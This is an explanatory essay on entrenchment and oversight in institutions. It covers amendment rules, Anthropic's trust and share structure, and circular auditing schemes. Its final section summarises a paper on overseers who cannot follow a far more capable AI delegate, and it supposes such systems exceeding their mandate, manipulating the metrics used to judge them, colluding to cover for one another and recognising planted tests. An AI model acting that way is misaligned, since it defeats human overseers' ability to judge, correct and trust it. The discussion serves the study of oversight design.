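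Issacharoff and Pildes criticized a 1992 Supreme Court ruling on Hawaii's ban on write-in votes. Alan Burdick, a voter whose district had only one candidate, wanted to write in another name. The Court weighed the burden on his rights against the state's interest in orderly elections and upheld the ban. Issacharoff and Pildes would have asked how the ban affected competition in a state where one party had long dominated. It may greatly burden a party trying to gain a foothold, even if the burden on each voter looks small.

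Their approach has an advantage when the two main parties agree, as they did over California's map in 2001, because neither party will complain and no individual voter has lost the right to vote. But it is hard to say how much competition is enough. Nathaniel Persily objected in 2002 that a district with a safe incumbent may contain people who agree with one another, and that judges have no good measure of a healthy political market. In 2019 the Supreme Court went further and ruled that federal courts can't hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, because it found no manageable standard for judging them.

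Courts are also targets, so a court can guard the channels of change only if the people it constrains can't quickly replace its members. In Hungary, the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 with about 53 percent of the vote. It then changed how parliament nominates constitutional judges, enlarged the court from 11 members to 15, and barred it from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget.

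### Rules that take effect later

In March 1873 the US Congress raised its members' pay from $5,000 to $7,500 a year and backdated the rise by two years, so even members who were about to leave collected $5,000. Public outcry led Congress to repeal the rise within a year.

James Madison had proposed a remedy in 1789, an amendment under which a change in congressional pay could take effect only after the next House election. Too few states ratified it at the time. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student in Texas, found the proposal, wrote a paper on it, and began a letter-writing campaign urging state legislatures to ratify it. The proposal became the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992.

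Adrian Vermeule's *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) describes rules that make decision-makers uncertain whether they will gain or lose from what they decide. Delaying a rule's effect until after an election does this. Requiring a rule to apply to everyone has a similar effect, because it stops legislators from writing one for a named friend or enemy.

Delaying a new privilege restrains entrenched leaders least, because they are the most likely to still be in office when it starts. Suppose a privilege starts ten years after the vote, and office-holders leave at a constant yearly rate. At the 23 percent turnover of the German Empire's ministers, someone who votes for the privilege has about a 7 percent chance of still being there to enjoy it. At the 2.5 percent turnover of the longest-serving Social Democratic leaders, the chance is 78 percent. Members of the US House usually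 win re-election, so a delay of one election doesn't make them very uncertain about whether they will benefit.

Congress also found a way to get regular raises without voting for each one, through a 1989 law that adjusts members' pay each year by a formula. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled that one election after the law's passage was enough to satisfy the amendment for all later adjustments. Yet for more than a decade after 2009, members voted every year to refuse the raise. They seem to have been restrained more by fear of their constituents than by the amendment.

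South Korea delays the effect of changes to its presidential term limit. Under its constitution, an amendment that lengthens the president's term or permits re-election doesn't apply to the president in office when the amendment is proposed. This rule is meant to stop presidents from evading term limits by amending the constitution, which is the most common method. A president could still try to repeal the protective clause first, or replace the whole constitution, but either would make the motive much more obvious.

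Vermeule concedes that people who can't tell whom a rule will affect also have less reason to work hard on it, and may know less about its consequences. An organisation that needs a quick repair, such as a patch for a flaw in its smart contracts, can't wait for the next election. Delay therefore works better for rules about pay, terms and voting power than for operational changes.

### Amendment rules protect good and bad rules alike

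If operators can repeal a safeguard by simple majority, it lasts only as long as most of them find it convenient. The usual remedy is to require a larger majority for amendments, but that protects bad provisions as well as good ones. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so any 13 can block it, and the 13 smallest hold about 4 percent of the population. This difficulty has protected freedom of speech, but the original text also protected the slave trade by ruling out any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

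A bare majority can sometimes bind larger ones. In 2006, 57.8 percent of Florida's voters approved an amendment requiring 60 percent approval for future amendments, a threshold it did not itself meet. In 2024, a proposal to add a right to abortion to the state's constitution failed with 57.2 percent of the vote. Whatever one thinks of either measure, it is hard to see why the voters of 2006 should have had an easier task than those of 2024.

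An organisation can stop a simple majority from entrenching its rules by requiring any new voting threshold to pass by the majority it would impose. Five members of a committee of nine could not then raise the threshold to six. Hungary shows the limits of this safeguard. In 2011, Fidesz adopted a constitution that requires a two-thirds majority to change the electoral system and parts of tax and family policy. The safeguard would not have stopped Fidesz, because the old electoral system had already given it a two-thirds majority.

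Another option is to require a larger majority for changes that benefit operators. A simple majority could shorten terms or order an audit, while loosening a limit on operators would take two-thirds. Someone would have to classify each proposal, and many would be mixed, such as a plan that halves the chair's term but doubles her budget. Splitting these into separate votes would solve some cases.

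Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. This prevents a temporary majority from changing the rules before voters have had a chance to replace it. It seems a good model for organisations that hold honest elections, but it does little for a DAO in which the same few wallets would decide both votes.

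Incumbents can also keep the rules as they are but change who is strong enough to use them. Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs call this *functional entrenchment* in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), and contrast it with the formal kind that courts usually worry about. A party can pass laws that weaken its opponents' allies, such as restrictions on unions that campaign for the other side. It can also admit new voters who are likely to support it. When Congress split Dakota Territory into two states in 1889, Republicans expected four friendly senators instead of two.

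Levinson and Sachs ask why the law condemns formal entrenchment but mostly ignores the functional kind, which can have the same result. Their own examples show why banning functional entrenchment would be difficult. Public pensions create millions of pensioners who vote to keep them, so a successful policy also entrenches itself. If a ban covered every law that strengthens its supporters, a government could hardly govern. Intent is also a poor test, because sincere and cynical reformers may pass the same law.

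Smaller organisations can still treat the distinction as a warning. A board that can't change the voting rules may still hire its supporters, fund friendly groups or pay staff in voting tokens. A constitution that protects only the text of the rules doesn't prevent any of this, which is a reason to put the budget and admissions under some outside check too.

### Overseers without shares

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has tried to protect its stated purpose from its investors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. But shareholders normally elect the directors and can replace those who sacrifice too much profit.

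The company therefore gave the power to choose most of the board to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five "financially disinterested" members whose share of the board appointments would grow over time to a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out the structure in five classes of stock:

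| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

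Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that trustees may not directly hold company stock, and that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The founders' power ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Until then, public investors can't outvote them. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their shares are voted in the same proportions as the public's.

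Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust blocks a takeover by investors who want more profit and less caution. The lawyers who helped design the trust defend it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a new way for a company to develop AI safely. They worked for Anthropic, so their support isn't independent, but the point about investors is sound because a trustee with no shares doesn't get richer by approving a risky product.

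Critics have mainly asked who can override the trust. Before the share sale, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. In early October 2026, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter contained no such override, and inferred that any mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. After the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. This is probably the best of the three guides to the present structure, since Mowshowitz could use the filing.

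If so, the trust can't restrain the founders on any question where the employees side with them. OpenAI's experience suggests that employees may well do so. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board had the legal power to do this, but Altman was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

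A trust with the right to appoint most of a company's directors can still lose its majority while a seat is empty. Anthropic announced that appointees of its trust had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Another of the trust's appointees resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. According to loops, that left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

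The trust is also not fully independent. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

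A trustee with no financial stake has less reason to abuse power but still needs a reason to use it well. The club member who stood to recover 10 wouldn't pay for an inquiry, and a trustee recovers nothing. Reputation and conscience may provide that reason. The four trustees in office in October included a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, who have reputations to lose. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

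Even a diligent trust acts indirectly, by choosing directors. Frazier has not seen an explicit rule that leaves the board to decide whether to release a powerful and potentially dangerous model. Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and a named procedure for stopping a release would be a good start. OpenAI has such a procedure on paper. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the foundation that controls the company can halt a release. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

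Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes as a record $81.3 billion. The trust has not yet had to oppose the founders in public, so nobody knows whether it would, or what would happen if it did.

### Guards who guard one another

Commissions, courts and trustees all need someone to watch them, and so do the people who watch them. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards a husband hired to watch his wife. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took the question as the title of his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Economists who design rules usually assume that people follow them. Hurwicz pointed out that people can also break the rules, for example by bribing the referee, so a rule works only if someone enforces it, and the enforcer can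 break the rules too.

The chain of guards need not be endless, because guards can watch one another in a circle. Suppose an association has three branches. The treasurer of the first audits the second, the treasurer of the second audits the third, and the treasurer of the third audits the first. Each could steal 10. An audit takes effort worth 1 to the auditor and always uncovers a theft, and the thief must then return the 10 and pay a fine of 5. Auditors also check whether the person they audit did her own audit, and the fine for skipping it is 3.

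If each treasurer expects the others to do their jobs, he loses 5 by stealing, and loses 3 by skipping an audit but only 1 by doing it. All three therefore stay honest and do their audits without a chief auditor. But if each expects the others to do nothing, he loses nothing by skipping an audit, so nobody audits and everybody steals. Because the same rules support both outcomes, an organisation needs some way to get the treasurers auditing from the start and keep them doing it, such as publishing every audit so that a missing one is obvious.

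The guards in the circle must also be able to understand one another's work, fines must be collectable, and false accusations must be penalized. Above all, the guards must not collude. If the three treasurers agree to steal 10 a year each and approve one another's accounts, nobody in the circle has a reason to complain. If the scheme has a 90 percent chance of surviving from each year to the next, it is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, to each of them. A reward for exposing it would have to exceed 100, ten times what each treasurer steals in a year, to tempt a purely selfish treasurer who expected to go unpunished either way.

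When people who collude face punishment, it takes a smaller reward to persuade one of them to inform on the others. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Randomly changing which auditor checks which treasurer also helps, since a treasurer can't make a lasting bargain with an auditor she won't meet again. The danger is greatest in small groups of people who have known each other for decades, which is a problem for organisations whose officers rarely change.

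Lazy auditors are a separate problem, because if nobody steals, an auditor who reports "no theft" without looking is always right. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes planting a few faults. The association secretly asks a treasurer to misplace some money in one audit out of ten and pays the auditor for finding it. If an inspection costs the auditor 1, any reward above 10 makes every inspection worthwhile. The scheme fails if the treasurer warns the auditor, so it depends on preventing collusion.

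Hurwicz also considered people who enforce rules because they believe in them. One such person can be enough if the others can't remove or isolate her. But in most organisations the last guards are the ordinary members, who have the same monitoring problem that made the other guards necessary. Guards who watch one another in a circle can reduce how much members have to watch, perhaps to a few published signs that something has gone wrong.

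### Overseers who can't follow the work

All of this assumes that a guard can tell good work from bad, but Michels's party members and Fagor's worker-owners often couldn't. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the delegate is an AI system far more capable than any human institution.

Rost starts with central banks, whose officials know more about money than the legislators who oversee them. Three checks constrain the banks: they publish their reasoning, they have to answer legislators' questions, and governments can replace their leaders. If one check is weak, the others can still work. For example, a bank that explains itself badly can still lose its leadership.

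Rost argues that the checks fail together when the gap in ability is large enough. Legislators can't follow the published reasoning, can't tell whether an answer is good, and don't know when a replacement is due. If each check misses an abuse one time in five and the misses are independent, all three miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if all three depend on one committee's ability to understand the problem, and the committee fails to understand it one time in five, all three miss the abuse 20 percent of the time. Adding a fourth check that relies on the same committee wouldn't help.

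The right remedy depends on why overseers can't follow a system's reasoning. When Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, its maker kept the method a trade secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem. Rost distinguishes such *opacity* from *incomprehensibility*, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access, so publishing more documents wouldn't solve the problem.

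The delegate's powers would also tend to grow. Legislators who see it do well in one field may give it another, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis, it could exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because the intervention worked. This is oligarchic drift even though nobody is seeking power, and it closely follows the first steps of Michels's argument.

Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition, because the paper calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the delegate well enough for the usual checks to work. The paper gives no way to measure how close a real institution is to that point. The claim that checks fail *together* is more substantive, and researchers could test it by giving the same overseers increasingly difficult work to judge and recording whether their errors start to coincide.

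The gap may also matter less in some jobs than in others, because checking can be much easier than doing. A member who couldn't run a treasury can still compare its accounts with the bank balance, and a legislator who couldn't set interest rates can read the inflation figures. Rost likewise suggests limiting such a delegate to fields where people can judge it by results. The restriction is sensible, but someone other than the delegate has to measure the results, since a very capable delegate could learn to influence the figures people use to judge it.

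Rost also suggests having several capable systems check one another, as in Hurwicz's circle. This would narrow the gap between guard and guarded, because each system could follow the others' work. It would also make collusion harder for human overseers to detect. If the systems report no problems, the overseers can't easily tell whether they are honest or have learned to cover for one another. Planting faults would give the overseers some evidence, provided the systems couldn't recognise the tests.
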